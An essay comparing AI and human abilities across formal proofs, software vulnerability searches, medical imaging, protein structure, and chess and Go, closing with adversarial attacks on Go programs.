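Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. Mathematicians began a project to formalise it in 2024 and expected the work to take years. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that dozens of Claude agents had completed the formalisation in 11 days. The agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and used 29,500 intermediate theorems. A researcher occasionally told them what to do next.

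Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform with a shared map of the theorems, which let each agent see what was ready to prove.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run with 1,000 agents, a newer model and no researcher directing the work. The agents shared tasks and notes through an ordinary database and finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first run, although the number of agents had probably grown more than ninefold. The second team also had a head start, because it received 47 lemmas (smaller theorems) that the first team had already proved and a list of 60 statements to prove. Its proof was a seventh as long as the first team's, so the number of lines is a poor measure of how much mathematics a team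 has done.

An even larger project concerned the classification of finite simple groups. A group describes symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification theorem lists them all. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totalling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents, which formalised the whole proof in 24 days and wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean.

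Han reports that 15 people needed six years to formalise one part of the classification, the Feit–Thompson theorem. That is 90 person-years if they worked on it full time, which they probably didn't. The original proof was 255 pages long. At the same rate per page, the whole classification would take about 5,000 person-years. People could do the work in principle, but probably no one would pay for it.

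The agents' advantage was therefore quantitative, though the work involved more than copying. Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where the published argument needed correction or a different approach. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found a problem in a published argument for the theorem and took a different approach. The project also produced a new result in group theory.

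### Software flaws that people had missed

Searches for security flaws offer a more direct test, because the software's maintainers can judge whether a skilled person could have found the same flaws. In April 2026, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that the latest version of the Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found. Two versions earlier, Firefox had included 22 fixes for flaws that an earlier model found.

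Mozilla did not think that Anthropic's Mythos model had found a different kind of flaw in Firefox. It said it had seen no bugs that "couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. The article adds that no human team could have found all 271 so fast.

This is good evidence for a quantitative advantage, but it has two weaknesses. Mozilla's developers made the judgement after seeing the flaws, and a flaw often looks easier to find once someone has pointed it out. An elite researcher is also a demanding baseline. Most software projects do not have such a researcher, so the model may offer them something they could not otherwise get.

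The same model found much less in curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. According to Security Affairs' *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw*, other tools had already searched curl's code extensively. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* reports that Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Stenberg did not run the search but received a report from someone with access to the model.

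The two results fit together if the model's main strength is coverage. Firefox had many flaws that skilled people could have found but hadn't had time to look for, while curl had few left. If the model could recognise kinds of flaws that nobody else could, it should have found more of them in curl, unless curl contained hardly any. Genewein and colleagues mention a larger search, in which AI found and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system. We can't tell from the number alone how many of those a person could have found.

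Stenberg values AI tools in general and considers them significantly better at finding flaws than older code analysers. They also tend to find problems that no user has run into. He reports on his blog that 41 of 45 AI findings identified real problems. Most of the fixes still took human work, and eleven of the bugs still had to be dealt with at the time of writing.

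## Patterns in medical and scientific data that experts did not see

In 2017, a team at Google trained a network to tell men's eyes from women's in ordinary photographs. Eye doctors had examined such photographs for decades without noticing a difference, so they could not have said that an elite expert could have found it. By contrast, Mozilla's developers thought that an elite researcher could have found every flaw that AI found in Firefox.

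In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. They used images from 284,335 patients for training and tested the networks on about 13,000 others. The networks predicted sex with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97. This means that, given a random pair of photographs, one of a man's retina and one of a woman's, they would give the man's the higher "male" score about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

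The networks also estimated age with an average error of 3.3 years, compared with 7.1 years for guessing the average age for everyone. Their estimates of body mass index were barely better than guessing the average.

Poplin and colleagues then trained a network to predict who would have a major heart or circulation problem, such as a heart attack, within five years. It reached an AUC of 0.70, against 0.72 for SCORE, a European risk formula that uses age, smoking, blood pressure and similar information. Only 150 people in the test group had such a problem, too few to show which method predicted better. Age alone gave an AUC of 0.66, and the networks could estimate age from the photograph, so the picture may have added little to what a doctor already knows. But a photograph is quick and needs no blood sample.

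### How faint signals add up

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers that give the colour at each point. The first layer slides small filters across the grid. Each filter multiplies the numbers in a small patch by its weights and adds the results, so it may produce a high value wherever a dark line crosses a bright background. Later layers apply more filters to these values and respond to larger structures, such as a forking blood vessel. The last layers combine values from the whole image into a single score.

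Poplin and colleagues' network had 22 million weights. Training adjusts them even when this reduces the error only slightly, so the network can keep a clue that is nearly useless by itself. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues later found that the total length of the blood vessels in retinal photographs is about 2 percent greater for men than for women. But this length varies by about 10 percent among people of the same sex, so if you compared a man and a woman, the man would have the longer vessels in only about 56 of 100 pairs.

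The difference between the averages is about 0.2 standard deviations. If a network combines *n* independent clues of that strength, the separation grows to 0.2 × √*n*. For clues that follow a bell curve, the share of pairs it gets right is:

Φ(0.2 × √*n* / √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution

| Independent clues | Pairs right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 25 | 76% |
| 100 | 92% |
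| 180 | 97% |

Real clues overlap, so a network would need more of them, or some stronger ones. A doctor might be able to weigh five such clues by eye, but not 180.

Whether a model can find patterns that experts missed also depends on the source of its labels. A model trained on pathologists' labels mostly learns to repeat their judgements, including their mistakes. Poplin and colleagues took each patient's sex from records, so the network could learn a connection between the photographs and sex that no reader of the photographs knew about.

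### A weak heart in a routine recording

An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Doctors use it to find problems such as disturbed rhythms, but they normally need an ultrasound scan to measure how strongly the heart pumps. In 2019 a team at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, paired the recordings of 44,959 patients with their ultrasound results and used them to train a neural network to identify hearts that pumped out 35 percent or less of the blood in the main chamber with each beat.

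On 52,870 other patients, the network had an AUC of 0.93. It detected 86 percent of the patients with weak hearts and wrongly flagged 14 percent of the others. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography in cardiovascular disease management* (Siontis, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2021) describes the patterns such networks can use as largely unrecognisable to human readers.

Some of the false alarms may have been early warnings. Among patients whose ultrasound showed no weakness, those the network flagged were about four times as likely as the others to develop it later. The network may have responded to changes that came before the weakness, or to a general risk of heart disease.

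Most people have healthy hearts, so even a fairly accurate test produces many false alarms. If 30 people in a group of 1,000 had weak hearts, the network would flag 26 of them and 139 of the others. About one flagged person in six would have the condition. *Deep learning for electrocardiogram interpretation* describes a European test in which the share was higher, at 39.9 percent. An ultrasound scan can then show whether each flagged person has the condition.

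Trials have partly confirmed that this helps doctors. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* describes EAGLE, a trial that randomly assigned groups in primary care to receive the AI's results or not. Doctors who received the results made more new diagnoses of weak heart pumping within 90 days. Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* that a device cleared by the US regulator was also accurate in four American health systems, though they identify the compatibility of recording formats as a problem.

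### Cancers on scans that radiologists had read as clear

People sometimes have an abdominal CT scan for an unrelated reason and learn a year or two later that they have pancreatic cancer. In 2026 another Mayo Clinic team published results for REDMOD, a system that searches these earlier scans, which radiologists had read as normal, for signs of the disease. REDMOD first outlines the pancreas automatically. *Can a Radiomic AI Model Facilitate Earlier CT Detection* (Hall, 2026) reports that REDMOD then uses 40 radiomic features, which are numerical measures of properties such as tissue texture.

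HealthDay's *AI model IDs pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma at prediagnostic stage* (2026) reports that researchers trained REDMOD on 969 patients and tested it on 493 others, 63 of whom were later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer. REDMOD flagged 73 percent of these cancers, a median of about 16 months before diagnosis. Expert radiologists who examined the same scans without AI found 39 percent, according to AuntMinnie's *AI algorithm beats radiologists at spotting early pancreatic cancer*. On scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, REDMOD found 68 percent of the cancers and the radiologists found 23 percent.

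The original readings found none of these cancers, so the 39 percent is a rough estimate of the share that a deliberate second look can find. That part of REDMOD's success probably depends on attention, which is a quantitative advantage. Its lead over the second readers is more likely to be a qualitative advantage, although they might have narrowed it if someone had taught them what REDMOD measures.

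The evidence is still limited. With only 63 cancers, chance could move the 73 percent figure by about 11 points in either direction. The study was also retrospective, meaning the team ran REDMOD on old scans and no patient's treatment depended on the result. AGA's *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT more than a year before* notes that the findings need a prospective test, on patients whose outcome nobody knows yet.

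False alarms will matter more in such a test because cancer is far rarer in ordinary practice than in the 2026 test set, where 13 percent of the patients went on to have it. If one scan in 500 came from a person with hidden cancer and REDMOD wrongly flagged one healthy person in ten, it would flag nearly 70 healthy people for each cancer it found.

Breast screening has stronger evidence, from the randomised trial ScreenTrustMRI, published in *The Lancet* on 30 November 2026. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) finds tumours that mammograms (breast X-rays) miss, but it takes too many resources to offer to everyone (Gudmundsson, 2026, *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*). The trial's Swedish researchers therefore used AI to score women whose mammograms had shown no cancer, and randomly assigned high-scoring women to have an MRI or not.

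*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports results for 1,315 women over 27 months. The trial counted cancers that appeared between screenings, had grown beyond 15 millimetres or had reached the lymph nodes. The rate was 26.1 per 1,000 women without an MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with one, so the scans prevented about one late discovery for every 47 women scanned.

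All 1,315 women had high AI scores, so the random assignment tested the MRI rather than the AI. Judging the AI's choice of women requires comparing it with another way of choosing them. An earlier Dutch trial, DENSE, offered MRI to women with very dense breast tissue, which radiologists can see on a mammogram. MRI prevented 4.1 cancers between screenings per 1,000 women in DENSE and 19.4 in the Swedish trial. This suggests that the AI chose much better than density alone, though the trials also differed in other ways. Khusainov (2026), in *Искусственный интеллект подсказал, кому после маммографии нужна МРТ груди*, adds that nobody yet knows whether the approach reduces deaths, and that regulators have not approved the software.

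### Is the network reading the body or the scanner?

A network may use any feature of an image that helps predict the label, even one with no medical meaning. Suppose one hospital treats sicker patients than others do, and its scanner leaves a dark border on images. A network could then predict illness from the border, and its accuracy would fall sharply when the hospital replaced the scanner.

Testing a network on data from another source can help reveal such artefacts. The network in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* identified the patient's sex in 86.5 percent of photographs from the same database as its training data, but in only 78.6 percent from an outside eye clinic. The drop seems to be due mostly to eye disease, which many of the clinic's patients had, rather than to an artefact. The network's accuracy at the clinic was 85.4 percent for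 healthy eyes and 69.4 percent for eyes with disease affecting the fovea, the centre of the retina.

Researchers can also remove possible clues before training. A Canadian team studying sex differences in eyes with diabetic damage matched its male and female patients for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease, according to the Centre for Brain Health's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes related blindness risk prevention*. The network therefore could not use differences in these traits as a proxy for sex.

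*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy et al., 2021) reports that networks could tell from a chest X-ray whether a patient identified as Black, white or Asian, with AUCs between 0.96 and 0.99. This was so surprising that the researchers ran many more tests, since race is a social category and radiologists know of no reliable sign of it in an X-ray.

If a suspected clue explained this result, it should predict race well by itself, or the networks should do much worse without it. The AUCs below are for identifying Black patients, except in the last row, which is for white patients.

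| Possible explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital's equipment | Use the network on another hospital's images | 0.96–0.98 |
| Body size | Predict race from body mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |
| Different illnesses | Predict race from diagnoses alone | 0.57–0.61 |
| Denser bones | Dim the brightest parts of the image | 0.94–0.96 |
| A marker in one corner | Blank out one ninth of the image | 0.90–0.91 |

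None of these explanations accounts for the result. Banerjee and colleagues think scanner settings or technicians' habits could contribute but are not enough to explain it, partly because two of the hospitals imaged everyone in the same places and in the same way. Still, a test on another hospital's images cannot reveal an artefact that is present in both sets of images.

Banerjee and colleagues also filtered out everything except fine detail, until radiologists could not tell that the images were X-rays. The networks still identified race, so they could not have been relying only on large visible structures. But traces of the scanner's processing could also survive in fine detail, so the result is weak evidence that the networks were responding to anatomy. The researchers never found out which features the networks used.

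A hidden signal of this kind can do harm even if nobody wants a network to predict race. Banerjee and colleagues added a new final layer to a network they had trained only to detect disease, and it could then identify Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. A diagnostic network might therefore use race in its decisions and make more mistakes for one group, and a radiologist could not see this in the images. A hospital could check for such a disparity by comparing the network's error rates across groups in its records.

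### Fifteen minutes of training

If a network has found a real difference between eyes, people may be able to learn it. Delavari and colleagues tested this with male and female retinas. They first trained a network on about 3,300 photographs and mapped the areas that most affected its score. They also altered photographs to make the network score them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick, tube-like vessels and a sharper optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

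The team drew up 14 hypotheses from these pictures. Nine held up in 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again in another 400. On average, the vessels in men's eyes had a greater total length, more branches and more branching points, and they covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker in men.

The team then recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Each participant saw 100 pairs of images and picked which eye in each pair was a man's. Before training, the ophthalmologists got 51.6 percent right and the others 52.0 percent, neither clearly better than guessing. After about 15 minutes of explanation and practice, the ophthalmologists got 65.9 percent right and the others 66.2 percent.

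The AUC is also the share of pairs ranked correctly, so these scores are comparable with the networks'. The network that supplied the clues had an AUC of 0.73 on photographs from its own hospital and 0.66 on a public collection. People had therefore learned to do roughly as well as that network, but they still did far worse than Poplin and colleagues' network, which scored 97 percent after training on about 540 times as many images.

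People were probably limited more by the clues than by their eyesight. If the five differences were independent, an ideal observer who combined them would get only about 65 percent of pairs right. But the differences overlap, since a retina with more branches also has more branching points, so people may have picked up something extra during practice. A longer list of clues might improve their accuracy. Delavari and colleagues cite a study by Yamashita and colleagues that measured about 40 features of retinal photographs and combined those that differed between the sexes. The combination classified 77.9 percent of individual eyes correctly, although testing so many features on the same images may have inflated the result.

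A pattern is easiest to teach when people can recognize it mostly from one clear clue. Telling male from female day-old chicks was thought to take years of practice, until Biederman and Shiffrar identified a simple distinguishing feature. Beginners who were told about it soon did as well as the experts. Researchers have also taught chess grandmasters ideas extracted from a chess program. A network that relies on hundreds of faint clues is much harder to learn from, even if someone can describe each clue.

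### AlphaFold and the laboratory

AlphaFold is a different case, because laboratories could already measure the protein shapes it predicts. In 2020 it entered a contest whose organisers provided the sequences of proteins with newly measured but unpublished shapes, so it could not have memorised the answers. Its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom.

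AlphaFold's input includes related proteins from many species. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein often change together as the protein evolves, so positions that change together are likely to be close. Biologists already knew this, but nobody could combine thousands of such hints in their head.

The result for AlphaFold differs across the four comparisons. More time would not help a biologist who had only the sequence and a pencil, because no known method is short enough to carry out by hand. Colleagues can sometimes help. In 2011, players of the online game Foldit built a model of a viral protein that let scientists solve its structure after more than a decade of failed attempts, though the players had software scoring each attempt and did not rely on thought alone. People who were taught how AlphaFold works would understand the principle but still be unable to do its arithmetic.

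Biologists with laboratory tools can measure protein shapes, usually more accurately than AlphaFold predicts them. AlphaFold's advantage is therefore qualitative over people without a laboratory and mostly quantitative over people with one. The electrocardiogram network is similar, since an ultrasound scan directly measures what the network infers.

AI has a large quantitative advantage in working out protein structures. Google DeepMind has published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, while laboratories add roughly 15,000 measured structures a year to the main public archive. Biologists can measure almost any protein they particularly care about, but measuring 200 million at that rate would take more than 13,000 years.

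### Laws too diffuse to explain

In 2026 the economist Noah Smith suggested on his blog Noahpinion that much of the world may follow "cloud laws", causal regularities that AI can use but that are too complex for any one person to sense or explain. His main example is language. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind human communication and made little progress, whereas language models now write fluently even though nobody fully understands how. He suspects that economies, plasmas and turbulent air may follow cloud laws too.

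Smith uses the idea to argue against François Chollet, who thinks that groups of people with ordinary computing tools can approach AI's level in science. According to Smith, a group can only work with patterns that one member can notice and explain to another, while a computer can use a large, diffuse pattern without breaking it into pieces small enough to explain. If Smith is right, AI could have a qualitative advantage that adding more people to the group would not remove.

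Language is an odd example because people do sense its regularities. Children can hear that a sentence is wrong long before they study grammar, so language shows only that people can't write down all the rules. Retinal images fit Smith's description better, because ophthalmologists knew no rule for telling male from female retinas and couldn't sense the difference either. However, Delavari and colleagues described part of that difference in words and taught it in 15 minutes.

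REDMOD is a weaker example than it first seems. Radiologists cannot see the pattern it detects, but it relies on 40 measurements, and researchers can write down how to calculate each one. A pattern that people fail to see may also contain little new information. The retinal network predicted heart problems no better than a formula based on a few facts about the patient.

The medical cases also do not establish that the patterns are causal. Longer vessels help a network identify a man's eye, but they do not make the person male. Doctors can still use such a pattern to choose whom to examine, but to choose a treatment, they need to know what would happen if they intervened. This is harder to find out when the pattern is diffuse. In the X-ray study, Banerjee and colleagues could not isolate the signal in any one part of the image, so they could not say what produced it.

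Researchers could test Smith's idea by repeating the retinal experiment with a network as accurate as Poplin and colleagues'. They would extract as many clues from it as they could and give people weeks of practice instead of 15 minutes. If people came close to 97 percent, the pattern was merely unfamiliar. If people scored far below that and a program using the same written clues also fell short, then researchers had not managed to put much of what the network had learned into words.

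## Moves and concepts that chess and Go players did not have

Researchers can compare people and machines more precisely in chess and Go than in medicine. Every player has a numerical strength rating, a computer can grade every move, and researchers can give either side more or less time.

### What a rating means

Chess players have Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, put most amateurs between 1000 and 2000, and usually fewer than five people in the world above 2800. If a win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point, a player with a rating lead of *d* can expect this score per game:

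expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

| Rating lead | Expected points from 100 games |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 100 | 64 |
| 200 | 76 |
| 400 | 91 |
| 800 | 99 |

Players gain rating points when they score better than the formula predicts and lose them when they score worse. According to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), Magnus Carlsen still led the world in December 2026 with 2804, his lowest rating since 2010. Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were 12 points behind. A player with a 12-point lead is expected to score about 51.7 out of 100 over 100 games, so the three are almost equal.

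Chess programs, called engines, are rated separately from human players. CCRL (2026), a group that plays engines against each other, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in May. That is 988 points above Carlsen's rating, and by the Elo formula he would get about one draw in 150 games.

That prediction is unreliable because the two ratings come from different pools of players. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every engine would not change any prediction for games between engines. People and engines would have to play each other regularly to connect the two scales, and top players now seldom play engines. Stockfish is certainly far stronger than Carlsen, but the exact size of the gap is unknown.

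### Would more time close the gap?

Anderson and colleagues studied positions with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out the result of perfect play. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. In three-minute games between amateurs, the blunder rate hardly changed while a player had more than about ten seconds left, but rose sharply in the last few seconds.

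The difficulty of the position affected how often players blundered more than the time they had left. Players with about ten seconds left in positions where 40 percent of the legal moves were blunders erred less often than players with over a minute left in positions where 60 percent were.

*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) examined complete online games. Relative to the engine's best move, players lost an average of 0.60 pawns per move when they had more than half their time left, and 1.36 when they had less than 5 percent left.

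Some of this difference might arise because players run short of time in difficult positions. To separate the effects of time and difficulty, Dziwniel and Lu trained a network to imitate human moves, with the clock times as part of its input. People blundered in 11.6 percent of the positions where players had almost run out of time, and the network blundered in 11.4 percent. When the researchers changed only the clock input, to show plenty of time, the network's rate fell to 9.0 percent. If the network imitates people well, lack of time caused only about a fifth of these blunders.

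All these games lasted minutes, so they don't show how well a grandmaster would play with a month for each move. Correspondence chess gives players days per move, but it doesn't show this either, because its main organisation lets players consult engines.

Engines are easier to test with different amounts of time. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes an engine that was rated 1,658 when it played its network's preferred move without searching. With 100,000 searches per move, which took under five seconds, it reached 3,251, but the last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points. A person who examined one line of play every ten seconds would need 35 eight-hour days to examine 100,000 lines.

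The project also trained a much smaller network to imitate the large one. The small network reached a rating of 2,873 with 100,000 searches, while the large one reached 3,114 with only 10,000. The large network's better judgement therefore more than made up for doing a tenth of the searching. A person with more time but the same judgement may run into similar limits.

### Was a home computer superhuman in 1997?

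IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, with two wins, three draws and one loss. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* notes that the machine had 480 custom chess chips. Engines on home computers were then rated about 2400 to 2500, well below Kasparov.

Some people have argued that those home computers were already superhuman at chess, but slower than a person. They ran the same general kind of search as Deep Blue, so with enough time they should have found moves as good. A home computer a thousand times slower than Deep Blue would need 50 hours for a move that took Deep Blue three minutes, and nearly three months for a game of 40 moves.

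One objection is that a home computer had too little memory to use all that time well. Another is that people also play better with more time, and in the 1990s they seem to have gained more from it than engines did. A correspondence player could follow a few important lines very deeply, while an engine spent most of its time on moves that a good player would dismiss.

Both sides can be right, because only the computer gets extra time in the claim, while both players get it in the objection about correspondence chess. Superhuman play is also a very easy standard to meet if only the computer gets extra time. With unlimited time and memory, a program that tried every possible continuation would play perfectly, so the first such program would already have been superhuman.

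Computers are still much further ahead of people at arithmetic than at chess. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* points out that a cheap smartphone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime. The essay suggests that the gap in chess is smaller because the game partly depends on recognising complicated patterns, which brains do well.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

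In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the game's result.

AlphaZero then searches by playing out possible continuations. It favours moves to which the network assigns a high probability, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried. After each game, training brings the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual result. Improving the network strengthens the search, which then produces better examples for training the network.

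Stockfish, one of the best engines of the time, scored positions with a human-designed formula that added up features such as the value of the pieces, the safety of the king and the arrangement of the pawns.

AlphaZero and Stockfish played 100 games at one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, scoring 64 points out of 100, which is equivalent to a lead of about 100 Elo points. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second, nearly 900 times as many as AlphaZero's 80,000, but AlphaZero's better judgement outweighed that advantage.

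The ratio overstates the difference in computing, however, because AlphaZero did far more arithmetic for each position and ran on four chips built for neural networks. Training it also took a great deal of computing. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but 5,000 chips were generating practice games during those hours, which would have taken one chip more than two years.

Stockfish later combined fast search with its own neural network. According to *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), Stockfish 14 is very likely considerably stronger than AlphaZero, since its rating is about 200 points higher than that of the version AlphaZero beat.

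### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody managed to write good rules for judging Go positions, so programs had to learn from games. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games and then improved by playing against itself.

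In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones on the fourth line. Professionals usually avoided such moves because they let the opponent build solid territory along the edge, and some commentators thought this one was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply, and AlphaGo won the game.

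AlphaGo's model of human play had given the move a probability of about one in 10,000. That shows how unusual the move was, but not that people couldn't find it. In the fourth game, Lee found a brilliant move to which AlphaGo had given a similar probability, and he won his only game of the match.

Professionals could also study AlphaGo's moves afterwards. Lee later said, "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more." Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) quote him in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, which tests whether professionals as a group improved. They collected 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. They then used KataGo, a strong Go program, to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the move KataGo would have chosen.

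The quality of Go play changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, but it rose substantially afterwards. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues measured this by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in their data had played before. Before 2016, these new moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the study's quality index, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, they scored only 0.09 points lower.

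Shin and colleagues checked in several ways whether Go players had only memorised the programs' moves. About 60 percent of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's choice also improved, as did play between moves 21 and 50. By that stage, almost every game has reached a position no one has seen before, so memorised sequences are of little use.

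This is good evidence that professionals learned general ideas as well as particular moves. But it compares the years before and after AlphaGo, with no group of professionals who lacked access to the new programs. Some of the improvement could therefore have had other causes, although a sudden rise after decades of little change makes that less likely.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

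Go professionals had to work out the ideas behind the programs' moves for themselves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract ideas directly from AlphaZero's network and teach them to chess grandmasters.

Much of what AlphaZero learned was already familiar to people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the network's internal values, although it had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts it had learned that people did not already know.

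"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. Such positions probably involve something that the program learned late in training. For each position, the paper compared AlphaZero's chosen line of play with lines that the program had considered and rejected.

As the network processes a position, it produces a long list of internal values, *z*. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a list of weights, *v*. Multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results gives a score, *v* · *z*, for how strongly the concept is present. They looked for weights that satisfied this condition at every step:

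*v* · *z*(chosen line) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected line)

For a concept that AlphaZero chose moves to avoid, such as exposure to an attack, the researchers reversed the inequality. Many sets of weights can satisfy these conditions, so they chose the set with the smallest sum of absolute values. This makes most of the weights zero and keeps the concept simple.

Two filters then removed most of the candidates.

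- *Teachability:* Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right move in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Selecting for concepts that such a student did not yet know removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
- *Novelty:* They collected 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They kept a concept only if combinations of patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced it better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates.

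Fewer than 18 in every 1,000 candidates survived both filters.

An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names the students: Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion; Dommaraju Gukesh, who became world champion in 2024; Hou Yifan, a former women's world champion; and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept.

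The players first tried to solve the puzzles unaided. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred moves and some of its calculations for the same puzzles. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts for them, so they had to work out what the examples had in common.

| Grandmaster (not identified) | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
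| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) to 24 of 51 (47 percent). They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, worse on two and the same on three.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, where it attacked a knight and provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn. It then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. AlphaZero could later give up its queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together, and still have the better position. This sacrifice would lose without the pawn's advance, which weakened the opponent's king just enough for it to work.

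Grandmasters know about provoking weaknesses and about sacrificing queens, but they had missed that the two fitted together in this position. Schut and colleagues suggest that people fail to consider some good plans because they rely on principles that AlphaZero was never taught, such as protecting the king early and valuing pieces by their points.

### What four grandmasters can show

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. For eight gains, two losses and three ties that add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives at least 0.3. The gain is still unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published figure suggests.

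It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have started looking for stranger moves after seeing a dozen strange solutions, but think this is less likely with players who routinely search for surprising ideas. The experiment had no control group to test this. A future study could include puzzles based on concepts that a grandmaster had not studied. If scores on those puzzles rose just as much, the lessons would have taught a general habit rather than particular concepts.

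The scoring may also have understated how much the grandmasters learned, because it counted only AlphaZero's move as correct. Several grandmasters mentioned that move in their notes and then chose another.

The experiment shows that top players can probably learn something from AlphaZero's internal values, but four people are too few to show how much a typical grandmaster would gain or whether the lessons would improve anyone's results in real games. The experiment also doesn't measure what share of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn, because Schut and colleagues had selected ideas that a weaker network could learn from examples.

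AlphaZero's advantage disappears under the "teaching" comparison for the concepts that the grandmasters learned, much as part of the retinal network's advantage did after 15 minutes of practice. Even after the lessons, though, the grandmasters missed more than half the puzzles. Teaching also does not remove AlphaZero's advantage in finding such concepts and checking them against millions of positions.

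### A trick that beats the best Go programs

People have also learned to exploit Go programs' failure to recognise when a ring of their stones is in danger. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not defend the ring until it is too late.

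One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick and used it without a computer to beat several leading programs. The attacking program could beat KataGo even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move, far more than the 64 or so it needs to play better than any human.

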